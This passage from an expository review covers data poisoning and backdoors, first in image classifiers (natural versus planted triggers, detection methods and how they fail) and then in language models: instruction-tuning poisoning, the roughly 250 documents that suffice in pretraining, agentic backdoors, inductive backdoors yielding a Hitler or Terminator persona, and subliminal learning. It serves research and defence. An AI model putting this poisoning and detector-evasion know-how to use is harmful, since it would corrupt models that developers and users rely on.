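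On CIFAR-10, robust features gave at least 79.1% of the normal accuracy under every method, while fragile features gave as little as 30.7%. On TinyImageNet, fragile features gave 64.5% of the normal accuracy with ordinary training on labels, 14.1% with a diffusion model and 7.4% with contrastive learning. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, and compare them to a backdoor pattern, which can also determine a network's answer without meaning anything.

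They also found that adversarial examples transfer well between architectures trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even with the same architecture. This weakens part of the reply to Wallace. Transfer between architectures shows that the new network didn't copy weights, but the shared pattern may still depend on how both networks were trained.

However, Li and colleagues' results don't show that the patterns are absent from normal pictures. Training without labels does little to make a model represent a faint pattern when most of the picture shows something else, even if that pattern would predict the label very well. Li and colleagues call a feature truly useful only if it works under every method, while Ilyas and colleagues require only that it predicts the class. By Ilyas and colleagues' definition, the accuracy on normal pictures is still good evidence that many fragile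 features are real. Li and colleagues' definition is closer to what people mean when they say a classifier has understood what a dog is.

### What a poisoner can use

A poisoner has to influence a network that doesn't exist yet. Exploiting the quirks of an existing network works poorly for this, because a new network won't share them.

Nakkiran's figures let us estimate the difference. He points out that the names of the classes are arbitrary, so shifting every label in a next-class dataset back by one turns it into clean-label poison, in which each picture has its correct label and a faint alteration towards the next class. Poison made this way from the dataset by Ilyas and colleagues would ruin a new network, which would give normal pictures the previous class 43.7% of the time and the correct one only 16.2% of the time. Poison made with Nakkiran's non-transferring alterations and a limit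 per pixel would do much less harm, and the network would get 75.9% right. Fowl and colleagues later showed how severe the first kind of poison can be.

Developers' usual random crops and flips would probably further weaken poison made from the first model's quirks, since they removed most of the effect in Crawford and colleagues' test. Patterns that many networks share are more likely to survive. But if Li and colleagues are right, poison made from the shared patterns of a network trained on labels may do less damage to a network that learns its representations without labels, though their experiments didn't test poisoning directly.

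The pattern doesn't have to be a real feature of normal data either. The bright corner pixel that Gu and colleagues used and the random patterns that Tao and colleagues used work because they predict the labels in the poisoned training set and a new network can easily learn them. So training methods that remove quirks are unlikely to stop this kind of poisoning.

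## Can a planted pattern be told apart from a natural one?

Nobody can reliably tell a planted pattern from a natural one using the training data alone. A model learns from the pictures and their labels in the same way, whoever supplied them. Detection also requires pictures known to be clean, a record of who supplied each picture, a person's judgement about which patterns ought to matter, or something similar. Many published detectors do well against the attacks they were designed for, but each relies on an assumption that an attacker may be able to break.

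### Why a trigger is one more feature

Most defences treat poisoned examples as outliers, an idea borrowed from robust statistics. If ten entries in a list of 1,000 adult heights read "4 metres", we can delete them because we know roughly how heights are distributed. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, point out that nobody knows how photographs are distributed in a comparable way. They argue that, without strong assumptions about the data, a planted trigger can't be told apart from a natural feature.

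In one imaginary dataset, an attacker pasted hats onto 100 cat photos, and in another, 100 owners photographed their cats in hats. If the image files are identical, any detection program gives the same answer for both datasets, so it is wrong about one of them. It can do better than guessing only by assuming that one history is more likely than the other.

Khaddaj and colleagues support the argument with examples rather than a theorem. They generated pictures of hats and pasted them onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures without changing the labels. The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. They suggest that more careful editing could make the hats look natural.

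An attacker may not need to touch the training data. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a normally trained network label it "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues also cite a 2019 finding that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures of other classes makes networks more likely to label them "deer". The tennis ball example is slightly unfair, since the ball is in the picture and ImageNet allows only one label. Antlers are harder for a detector to handle because they work as a trigger but are also a good reason to call an animal a deer.

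### Trigger-like weaknesses in clean models

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for natural triggers in 56 models that others had trained normally and put online. They say a model has a natural backdoor if one fixed way of altering inputs makes it give a chosen wrong answer, while a person would still see the original class. (They are a different group from the Tao and colleagues who studied adversarial training.)

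For each type of trigger used in published attacks, such as a patch or a colour filter, an optimiser searched for an alteration of that type that made the model assign as many inputs as possible to one class. The alteration could be no larger than the trigger in the published attack.

The search found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model put 93.82% of the 50,000 validation pictures in a single class. The planted patch in an earlier attack covered 4.6%. In 20 CIFAR-10 models, natural patches worked on 88.31% of test pictures on average. In one model that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the result for 90% of them.

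The total of 315 includes some doubtful cases. One type of trigger replaces half of the picture with half of a picture from another class. It worked 99.95% of the time on the CIFAR-10 models, but a person might well change their answer too. Smoothly warping the picture worked only 31.50% of the time, and Tao and colleagues concluded that this attack has no natural counterpart. This is an exception to the argument of Khaddaj and colleagues, so if one particular warp reliably changes a model's answers, an auditor has good reason to suspect an attacker.

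The training data seem to be the main cause. Triggers made using three CIFAR-10 networks also worked on networks with other architectures, usually on more than 70% of pictures and on about half in the weakest cases.

Still, an optimiser that searches a trained model may find patterns that never occur in a photograph. Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026), in *Statistical Adversaries*, avoided this by deriving patterns from ImageNet's pictures and labels, without optimising against any model. They looked for patterns strongly linked to certain labels, then used statistical controls to remove links that could be due to chance. A search this broad needs such controls, because checking 1,000 patterns against 1,000 classes takes a million tests, and a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 would produce about 1,000 false links.

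The patterns that remained changed the predictions of networks with different architectures, and their effect was more targeted than that of general image damage. But they appear to be weaker than planted triggers. According to an online summary of the paper by Mandal and colleagues, the target class moved up the network's ranking but did not consistently become its top answer.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

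A detector has to assume something, so Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, an assumption tied to what the attacker wants. They define a feature more narrowly than Ilyas and colleagues did, as a function φ that is 1 if a picture contains a certain pattern and 0 if it doesn't. The feature's support is the set of training pictures that contain the pattern.

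The output function *g*(*k*) measures how firmly networks assign pictures with the feature to their labelled class when exactly *k* training pictures have the feature. For each picture, they take the network's score for the labelled class minus its highest score for any other class. They average this over many networks, none of which trained on the picture in question. The feature's strength is

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*),

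or the effect of one more training picture with the feature. One more photograph of a rare dog breed helps a network recognise that breed, while one more photograph with sky in it makes little difference.

Suppose the trigger is in *p* training pictures and each network trains on a random share α of the data. The assumption is that, for some fixed δ above 0,

*s*(α*p*) for the trigger ≥ *s*(α*p*) for any other feature in *p* pictures + δ.

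Khaddaj and colleagues justify this by the attack's success. Without poisoned pictures, a network shouldn't give the attacker's label, so *g*(0) is low. If the attack works, *g*(*p*) is high. The average strength between these points is (*g*(*p*) − *g*(0))/*p*, so the strength must be high somewhere between them. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to look for the weaker one first.

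The cat-and-dog model shows that this doesn't guarantee that the strength is high at α*p*. With the penalty of 200(*a*² + *b*²) on large weights, a new marked cat scores about (*k* − 200)/(*k* + 200) when *k* marked cats in the training set are labeled "dog".

| Marked cats labelled "dog" (*k*) | Score of a new marked cat, *g*(*k*) | Effect of one more, *s*(*k*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.0100 |
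| 200 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 800 | +0.6 | 0.0004 |
| 1,800 | +0.8 | 0.0001 |

The attack becomes more reliable as *k* grows, but each additional poisoned picture adds less to its reliability, so a very large attack can look weak by this measure.

To see how *g* behaves in real networks, Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on a random 1% of CIFAR-10's training pictures and gave them all the same label. They then trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data, so the number of marked pictures varied around 250. Networks trained on more marked pictures assigned that label more firmly to other marked pictures, but their output on unmarked pictures hardly changed.

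### Finding the poisoned pictures

The researchers knew where the red squares were in that test, but a defender wouldn't, so the detector has to find the feature as well as measure it. Khaddaj and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the results of the 100,000 networks. For each picture, the formula predicts a network's output by adding up one weight for every picture in that network's training set. A positive weight means that training on one picture helps the network give the other its label.

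All the random training sets are the same size, so an extra picture with the trigger takes the place of one without it. The trigger's strength is therefore roughly the average weight from triggered pictures to one another, minus the average weight from all other pictures to the triggered ones. The detector looks for the group of pictures that most strongly support one another's labels. Feldman's memorisation score misses planted pictures because of this mutual support, which the detector uses to find them.

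Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the best group consists of exactly the poisoned pictures if the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin and the formula is accurate enough. Finding the best group among 50,000 pictures is too slow, so they start with a random group and swap pictures in and out as long as the result improves. They repeat this search many times, then remove the pictures that turn up most often.

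They tested this on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, each of which poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of the data. Half the attacks used wrong labels and half used correct ones. They first checked the assumption using the true list of poisoned pictures. In seven attacks, the measured strength was higher for a random poisoned picture than for a random clean one at least 97% of the time. In the eighth, this was true only 60.9% of the time, little better than guessing. That attack put wrong labels on 2,500 pictures. Each network trained on half the data, which contained about 1,250 of them, so adding one more made no difference. When each network trained on 30% of the data instead, the figure rose to 99.34%.

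The search, which doesn't use the true list, was less accurate, at 74.4% to 95.5%, but still accurate enough to stop all eight attacks. After the researchers removed the most suspicious tenth of the pictures, or a fifth in the attack that had caused trouble, new networks classified 83% to 85% of triggered pictures correctly. Without the defence, the figure had been as low as 10.67%. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Some loss is unavoidable, because if 750 pictures are poisoned and the defender removes 5,000, at least 4,250 of the removed pictures are clean.

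The researchers had information that a defender wouldn't have. Khaddaj and colleagues noticed the failure in the eighth attack because they knew which pictures were poisoned, and they removed more pictures there because they knew the attack was large. Each experiment required 100,000 networks. None of the eight attacks used hats on ImageNet, so the tests don't show whether the method can find the natural-looking trigger that motivated it. On a dataset without poison, the procedure would still remove the group it ranked highest, which might be the only photographs of a rare breed.

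### What other defences assume

Khaddaj and colleagues sort earlier defences by what they take for granted.

| Assumption | What the defence does | What breaks the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples look unusual inside the network | Removes outliers among the internal representations | Poison whose representations blend in with clean ones |
| The trigger is small | Searches for a small change that sends inputs to one class | A large object that nobody finds odd, such as a hat |
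| Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones | Keeps examples that help the network with the rest | Correctly labelled poison that also helps the network learn the class |
| Common patterns are enough for good accuracy | Combines many networks so that a few examples can't change the answer | Data in which rare examples matter |

Their comparison fits this explanation fairly well. Activation clustering, an outlier method, made almost no difference to an attack with wrong labels: networks classified 19.68% of triggered pictures correctly with it and 19.90% without it. Inverse self-paced learning, which relies on poisoned examples not helping with clean ones, restored accuracy to at least 85% in six attacks, and in those six it did better than the new method on both normal and triggered pictures. But it reached only 71.27% against an attack that put the trigger on correctly labelled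 pictures and poisoned 10% of the data, while the new method reached 84.66%. Correct labels alone didn't defeat it, since two of the six attacks it stopped also used them.

The assumption that triggers are small leads to both missed attacks and false alarms. Large triggers can go unnoticed, and *Natural Backdoor Datasets* makes the strong claim that physical objects used as triggers resist all defences designed for digital patterns. Small natural triggers make clean models look poisoned.

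Defences that combine networks come closest to avoiding the problem, because they don't depend on identifying the poison. Suppose a developer divides 50,000 pictures into 250 parts, trains one network on each part and has the networks vote. Each poisoned picture added to the data enters only one part, so it can change only one vote. If 150 networks answer "dog" and 100 answer "cat", an attacker has to change 25 votes to force a tie. The developer can therefore certify that adding 24 pictures, whatever they show, won't change the answer.

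The same arithmetic also limits the influence of rare examples that aren't poisoned. Twenty-four photographs of an unusual bird can influence at most 24 of the 250 networks, and each network learns from only about 200 pictures. According to Feldman's theory, a model needs such rare examples to be accurate. Consistent with this, Khaddaj and colleagues report that these methods can certify resistance to only a small number of poisoned examples without losing too much accuracy.

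### Separating injected triggers from natural ones

Scanners examine a finished model rather than its training data. They typically search for a small trigger and report the model as poisoned if they find one, so triggers that arise naturally in clean models cause false alarms. In one clean ImageNet model, a patch of 25 by 25 pixels resembling the eyes and beak of a junco, a small bird, made the model misclassify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos.

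Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, tried to remove such false alarms. (Their paper has no connection with the earlier work by Liu, Razavian and colleagues.) They reasoned that a natural trigger should work through the features that normally distinguish the two classes, whereas an injected one should work through others. Given a trigger that turns hummingbirds into juncos, their method has three steps:

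1. Find the smallest set of internal features that, when swapped between normal hummingbird and junco pictures, also swaps the model's answers. Call this set *M*₁.
2. Do the same for hummingbird pictures with and without the trigger. Call this set *M*₂.
3. Compare the sets. If they overlap enough, treat the trigger as natural.

The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger may hide the features of a hummingbird instead of adding those of a junco. Each set gives every internal feature a value from 0 to 1 according to how much of it has to be swapped. The overlap is large enough if

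Σ min(*M*₁, *M*₂) > β · min(Σ*M*₁, Σ*M*₂),

where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. A second check tests whether each set can do the other's job.

Tests of EX-RAY used models from TrojAI, a competition in which teams try to pick out poisoned models. The second round included 276 models with a coloured polygon as the trigger and 552 clean ones. An existing scanner caught 254 of the poisoned models but also flagged 218 clean ones. Adding EX-RAY reduced the false alarms to 19, but also reduced the number of poisoned models caught to 198. Overall accuracy rose from 71.0% to 88.3%. For colour-filter triggers in the third round, false alarms fell from 334 to 39, but the number of poisoned models caught fell from 213 to 149 out of 252.

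EX-RAY uses a few pictures of each class that are known to be clean, which lets it make progress on a problem that looks impossible to solve from the training data alone. If those pictures showed cats without hats, EX-RAY would probably classify a hat trigger as injected. It might classify the same trigger as natural if the pictures came from the poisoned dataset and many of the cats wore hats.

### How well detectors do in wider tests

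In *SoK*, the broadest recent check of backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers and ran more than 3,000 experiments. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet. Most tests used visible patches and wrong labels. Few included correctly labelled poison, and almost none included an attacker who knew about the defence. When Abad and colleagues tried a selection of defences on harder data and against less visible attacks, many of the published claims no longer held. They also note that researchers normally assume the defender has a trusted set of clean examples.

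Detectors also do much worse when less of the data is poisoned. The 2025 paper *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* tested detectors on equal numbers of clean and poisoned models, so guessing would be right half the time. For a detector called UNICORN, it contrasts a published accuracy of 95% when 5% of the data was poisoned with 54% when only 0.1% was. For another, BTI-DBF, the figures were 100% and 72%. The comparison may be biased against these detectors because the paper proposes a competing one, but the direction of the result is plausible. Low poisoning rates matter in practice because someone who can only post pictures on the web is more likely to control 0.1% of a dataset than 5%.

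A detector can also mistake an unusual training method for an attack. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that compares a language model's weights with those of clean reference models. The test flagged every backdoor in the paper, but its original version also flagged two clean models that were unusual only because training had changed their weights in steps a quarter of the usual size. A clean reference model therefore helps only if it resembles the suspect model in everything except the poison.

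### What information makes detection possible

Khaddaj and colleagues show that no detector can work on every dataset without making assumptions. This doesn't rule out detection in practice, because some assumptions are quite safe. For example, anyone who knows MNIST would be suspicious of a bright pixel in a corner that is dark in every normal digit.

Trusted pictures can justify a less obvious assumption if the pattern is common enough. If 20% of the cats in a downloaded dataset wear hats but only 1% of the cats in 1,000 trusted pictures do, the difference is too large to be chance. A small attack is harder to confirm. Suppose 20 of 5,000 downloaded cats (0.4%) wear hats. Even if hats were just as common among cats in general, a trusted set of 200 cat pictures would contain no hats about 45% of the time, so finding none would be weak evidence that the downloaded ones were planted. The trusted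 pictures also have to come from a different source, or they may contain the same poison.

A record of where each picture came from could distinguish a planted pattern from a natural one even when the pixels are identical. A set of 100 pictures of cats in hats would suggest an attack if one account had uploaded them all, and a fashion if they came from 100 unrelated owners. An attacker could open 100 accounts, but would then have to keep them from looking connected.

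Neither kind of evidence shows which patterns a classifier ought to use. A feeder helps to predict a hummingbird just as antlers help to predict a deer, but most people would want a classifier to use the antlers and ignore the feeder. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to find harmful misleading features in ImageNet systematically, by splitting a network's internal representation into components and making pictures of them. A person can look at these pictures and decide whether a component belongs to the class, whether it was planted or natural.

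Researchers disagree about how much the origin of a trigger matters. Liu and colleagues consider natural triggers inevitable and say that nobody should blame a model's creators for them, but that nobody should use a deliberately poisoned model. Tao and colleagues consider natural and planted triggers equally dangerous because an attacker can exploit either. Origin matters to someone choosing a supplier, who needs to know whether anyone tampered with the model, but someone worried about wrong answers has reason to fix natural triggers too.

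It may be possible to repair a model without knowing whether a trigger was planted or natural. Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model on pictures containing triggers that they generated during training. The success rate of natural patches fell from 94.99% to 26.93%, while accuracy on normal pictures fell only from 93.07% to 91.04%. Triggers that replaced half of the picture still worked every time after the retraining.

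## Do language models learn planted patterns in the same way?

Language models learn planted patterns much as image classifiers do. If a phrase predicts certain answers in the training text, the model tends to give those answers wherever the phrase appears. Language models also show two effects that the image experiments did not find. Training on one narrow subject can change a model's answers on unrelated subjects, and a model can pick up another model's preference from text that never mentions that preference.

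### What stands in for a wrong label

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training lowers −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that follows. Each token acts as the label for the text before it, so no annotator has to supply one.

Developers first pretrain language models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, and then use instruction tuning, which trains them on requests paired with good answers. In either stage, a false or slanted answer in the training data is the counterpart of a wrong label. If "Sydney" follows a question about Australia's capital, training raises the probability of "Sydney", just as a 7 labelled "3" moved the digit classifier's weights towards 3.

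An attacker can also plant behaviours that don't correspond to a class label, such as a tone, a bias towards a politician or a switch to another language. Many answers that show these behaviours aren't false, so checking them one by one is less useful than checking photograph labels.

### A hundred examples in instruction tuning

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) planted an association between a chosen phrase and positive labels. They added negative texts that mention the phrase, mislabelled as positive, to the tuning data of T5, a language model that is small by today's standards. The data covered ten tasks, five about sentiment and five about toxic language, with about 500 examples per task. Only five of the ten tasks contained poisoned examples.

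They then tested the model on 13 tasks that were not in the tuning data, such as judging product reviews and recognising hate speech. After training on 100 mislabelled examples, a model with 3 billion weights judged 92.8% of negative texts containing the phrase to be positive. Its accuracy on ordinary texts was unaffected. The model had evidently learned to treat the phrase as positive, whatever the task. The attack worked even when the phrase was an insult.

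Correctly labelled poison was weaker, succeeding 55.6% of the time with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400. The researchers chose faintly positive texts that a model would probably take for negative. Turner and colleagues' altered photographs worked on the same principle, in that the model relied more on the trigger because the rest of the image no longer predicted the label.

Larger models were more susceptible to this attack. With 100 examples, it succeeded more than twice as often on the model with 3 billion weights as on the one with 770 million. When Wan and colleagues tried to make the phrase disrupt every kind of task, including translation and summarising, the largest model was affected less than the smallest. Its average score fell by 25.0 points, compared with 36.9 for the smallest. The largest model had 11 billion weights.

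In that second attack, the planted answer was the phrase itself, but the poisoned models often gave useless answers instead, two characters long on average. They had learned to fail when the phrase appeared, which was broader than the rule in the data. The variety of the poisoned examples also mattered. When all 756 came from two tasks, scores on unseen tasks fell by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1-point drop when the phrase was inserted into an unpoisoned model's inputs.

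Image classifiers often learn triggered examples sooner than normal ones, but here the language model learned them later. Stopping after two passes through the data instead of ten lowered the attack's success rate from 92.8% to 21.4%, while accuracy on normal examples fell by only 4.5%. The triggered examples probably took longer to learn because their wrong labels contradicted what the model had already learned about negative texts in pretraining.

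Because the model learns the poisoned examples slowly, their loss is high early in training, which makes them easier to find. Removing the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss after two passes removed half the poisoned examples, and the attack then succeeded 35.2% of the time. After six passes, a developer would have had to discard 53.2% of the data to remove half the poisoned examples.

### Does the number or the share of poisoned documents matter?

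Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that far fewer documents can be enough to poison a model.

They pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The standard amount of data was about 20 tokens per weight, so larger models trained on more clean text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise.

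The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The effect of the 250 documents was about equally strong across sizes, even though they made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The ratio *k*/(*m* + *k*) from the Southwest planes helps to explain why, because *m* counts only the correct examples that contain the same pattern. If ordinary documents never contain the trigger, *m* stays at zero however much clean text the developer adds, just as normal digits never change the weight of a dark corner pixel. If the trigger were a common name, a larger dataset would also contain more correct text about it, so a fixed number of poisoned documents would probably not be enough.

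Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples in two further settings. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion weights, and planted a switch from English to German, varying the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%. They also tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate.

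When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples in each batch, the attack needed more of them in total, possibly because its success depends on how many gradient steps include poison. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour. The researchers did not test whether the behaviour survives the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, or whether more complicated behaviours need more poison.

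*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) addresses both gaps, using models meant to carry out actions as well as write text. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, one measure of the attack's success was 0.2% after pretraining, 22.5% after the first stage of later training and 20.0% after the last. The behaviour hardly showed until later training began, and that training did not remove it. At poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. In a corpus of 15 billion tokens, 0.01% is 1.5 million tokens, over three times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Teaching a model a harmful action therefore seems to take more poison than teaching it to produce gibberish, although each result at the two lower rates comes from a single training run.

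*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) shows that the number of poisoned examples needed also varies between models. In its tuning experiments, the planted behaviour was answering in German. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, trained with 100,000 clean examples, learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. Google's Gemma 3 4B, trained on 30,000 examples in total, never answered in German with 750 poisoned examples and did so 42.7% of the time with 3,000.

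Clean data had a mixed effect in these experiments. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the attack worked about equally well however much clean data the researchers added, up to 400,000 examples. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the attack once the average batch contained fewer than one poisoned example. When the researchers fixed the size of the training set and raised the poisoned share, the rate of German answers rose and then fell, so replacing some poisoned examples with clean ones could make the attack stronger.

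The number of poisoned documents still predicts the danger better than their share of the training data, at least for simple behaviours with a rare trigger. But 250 is not a universal threshold. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) instead describes poison as a share of tokens, and proposes that its effect follows different scaling laws in different regimes.

### From old bird names to the nineteenth century

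In most of these attacks, the model learned roughly what the attacker had planted. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025; abstract in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*, 2026) describes cases in which a model learned much more. In one, a model trained to give outdated names for bird species then answered questions on other subjects as if it were the nineteenth century. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

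At least two rules fit the bird data perfectly: use old names for birds, or answer as somebody in the nineteenth century would. The training examples are all about birds, so they don't distinguish between these rules. The model's answers fit the broader rule, although a person would assume the narrower one.

A likely reason is that the model already had the broad rule available. Pretraining text includes many nineteenth-century writers but hardly anyone who is old-fashioned only about birds. Suppose a model's tendency to give an old-fashioned answer is 3*g* + *b* for a question about birds and 3*g* for any other question. The weight *g* controls a general nineteenth-century style, which has a strong effect because the model learned it in pretraining, and *b* affects only answers about birds. Both weights start at 0, and training on bird questions raises the tendency for those questions to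 1.

Gradient steps change *g* three times as fast as *b* because *g* has a larger effect on the loss, so training ends at *g* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1. In this example, that happens without any comparison of the two rules. On questions about anything else, the tendency is now 0.9. If the training data also included enough modern answers on other subjects, the best fit would be *g* = 0 and *b* = 1, and the model would be old-fashioned only about birds.

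Betley and colleagues also collected 90 harmless facts that match Hitler's biography. None identifies him by itself, so someone checking them individually would find nothing to remove. A model trained on them adopted a Hitler persona and behaved harmfully in other ways. If each fact strengthens the model's association with Hitler a little, 90 small changes can add up without the model deducing whom the facts describe, much as the many weak measurements did in Tao and colleagues' model.

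In a third experiment, the training data described the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When the prompt gave a year that fits the first film, the model adopted the goals of the murderous Terminator in that film. Betley and colleagues call this an inductive backdoor, because the model learned both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising. Its knowledge of the films supplied what the training data left out, so a search of that data for harmful examples would find none.

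Researchers disagree about what determines how far the effects of such training spread. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) proposes that a model has a default persona, that particular opening texts can call up others, and that training under one of these texts spreads further if the persona it calls up is close to the default. In the paper's experiments, an earlier round of training brought these personas closer to the default, and later training then generalised more broadly.

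*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) instead found a nearly linear relationship between how often a trained model shows a behaviour on the subject of its training and how often it shows it on other subjects. The relationship appears after a standard transformation of both rates, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into about 2. Models from different families and of different sizes shared the same line. Training for longer or with larger steps mostly moved a model along this line, so a model that showed the behaviour less often on other subjects had usually also learned less of the behaviour on the training subject.

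However, changing only a model's later layers could alter the slope. For unsafe behaviour, this kept most of the effect on the training subject but reduced its spread to other subjects. The rule a model seems to infer therefore depends on both the data and which weights can change. This fits the example with *g* and *b* better than it fits the idea that the model identifies one correct reading of the examples.

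### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported an even stranger kind of generalisation in *Subliminal Learning*. Their main experiment starts with two copies of the same language model. They tell one copy, the teacher, to love a certain animal, and then have it continue lists of numbers. They filter out every answer that contains anything but numbers and train the other copy, the student, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the teacher's far more often than it did before this training.

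*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) describes several checks from the original study. Other language models could not find the animal by examining the numbers. Showing a model the lists in its prompt, rather than training it on them, didn't reveal the animal either. Shuffling the numbers within the answers destroyed the effect, so their order mattered as well as how often each appeared. The effect was largely limited to students built on the same base model as the teacher.

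*Beyond Owls* (2026) adds a controlled test of a skill instead of a preference. A teacher model was trained to count letters in words and then wrote answers to general instructions. A student trained on these answers became 16.8 percentage points better at counting letters. A second student, trained on answers to the same instructions from a model without the letter-counting training, stayed at the base model's accuracy of 26.6%. Training on general answers alone therefore could not explain the improvement.

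A teacher model with three weights can show how training one output changes an unrelated one. Suppose its score for a certain number is *w*₁ + *w*₂, its score for "cat" is *w*₂ + *w*₃, and all the weights start at 0. Training the teacher to give "cat" a score of 1 raises *w*₂ and *w*₃ to 0.5 each. Its score for the number also rises to 0.5, because both scores include *w*₂.

The student starts from the same weights and trains only to match the teacher's score for the number. This raises *w*₁ and *w*₂ to 0.25 each, so its score for "cat" also rises to 0.25. If the student had a different design, its score for "cat" might depend on *w*₃ and a fourth weight instead. It would then learn the number just as well, but its score for "cat" would stay at 0.

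Cloud and colleagues proved a general version, which Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, summarise. A small enough gradient step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. To see why, let Δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights, and let *J* be the matrix that gives the effect of small weight changes on the outputs. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. A step that reduces the squared difference moves the student in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ, and the overlap of this direction with Δ is

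Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = ‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0.

This argument doesn't depend on what the training text is about, but it does require a teacher whose *weights* have changed. It therefore covers the teachers that Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned, but not a teacher with only an added instruction, which has exactly the same weights as the student. It also doesn't establish how much of the preference the student will acquire.

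### What carries the preference

One early explanation, by Zur and colleagues in 2025, was that a model's output layer has too few dimensions to keep all its tokens separate, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers. Schrodi and colleagues later found that the effect doesn't require this link between tokens. They traced most of it to a few positions in the lists where a teacher with the instruction would choose a different token from a teacher without it. Ignoring those tokens in training removed the effect.

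Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the link between a model's favorite animal and the numbers it writes depends on meaning. A cat-loving model might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, or the link might be an accident of the weights. They added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas noise should have weakened it if the link depended on meaning. They conclude that accidental connections play a key role, but they don't claim that these are the only cause.

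*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also came to favour things similar to the teacher's choice. This happened with animals, cities and colours, and in all 30 conditions tested. The finding is compatible with the previous result, although it seems to point the other way. The connection between "cat" and certain numbers may be accidental, while the student's internal representation of cats still lies close to those of similar animals. Strengthening the representation of cats would then strengthen the nearby ones too.

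*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes what the student learns as a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal representation to push its answers in one direction. This helps explain why some animals transfer and others don't. Steering the model towards raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs hardly worked, and students didn't acquire these preferences from numbers either. Hadley and Gultepe found such a vector only in students whose teacher had been steered with one. When the teacher had an instruction instead, the student acquired the preference without the vector, so this may not explain the original experiment.

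Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on LoRA, a training method that keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of additions to them. The size of that set depends on a number called the rank. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights, rank 8 means 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Transfer was weaker at much lower or higher ranks, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights.

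The effect also depended on the text that opens each conversation. Qwen's standard opening instruction worked much like a trigger, though nobody had planted it. In one test, students trained with that instruction mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of their answers when it was present, compared with 8.9% before training. The figure was never above 13.1% with no opening instruction, or above 19.9% with one that named ChatGPT instead of Qwen. For cats and eagles, switching off the trained additions only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

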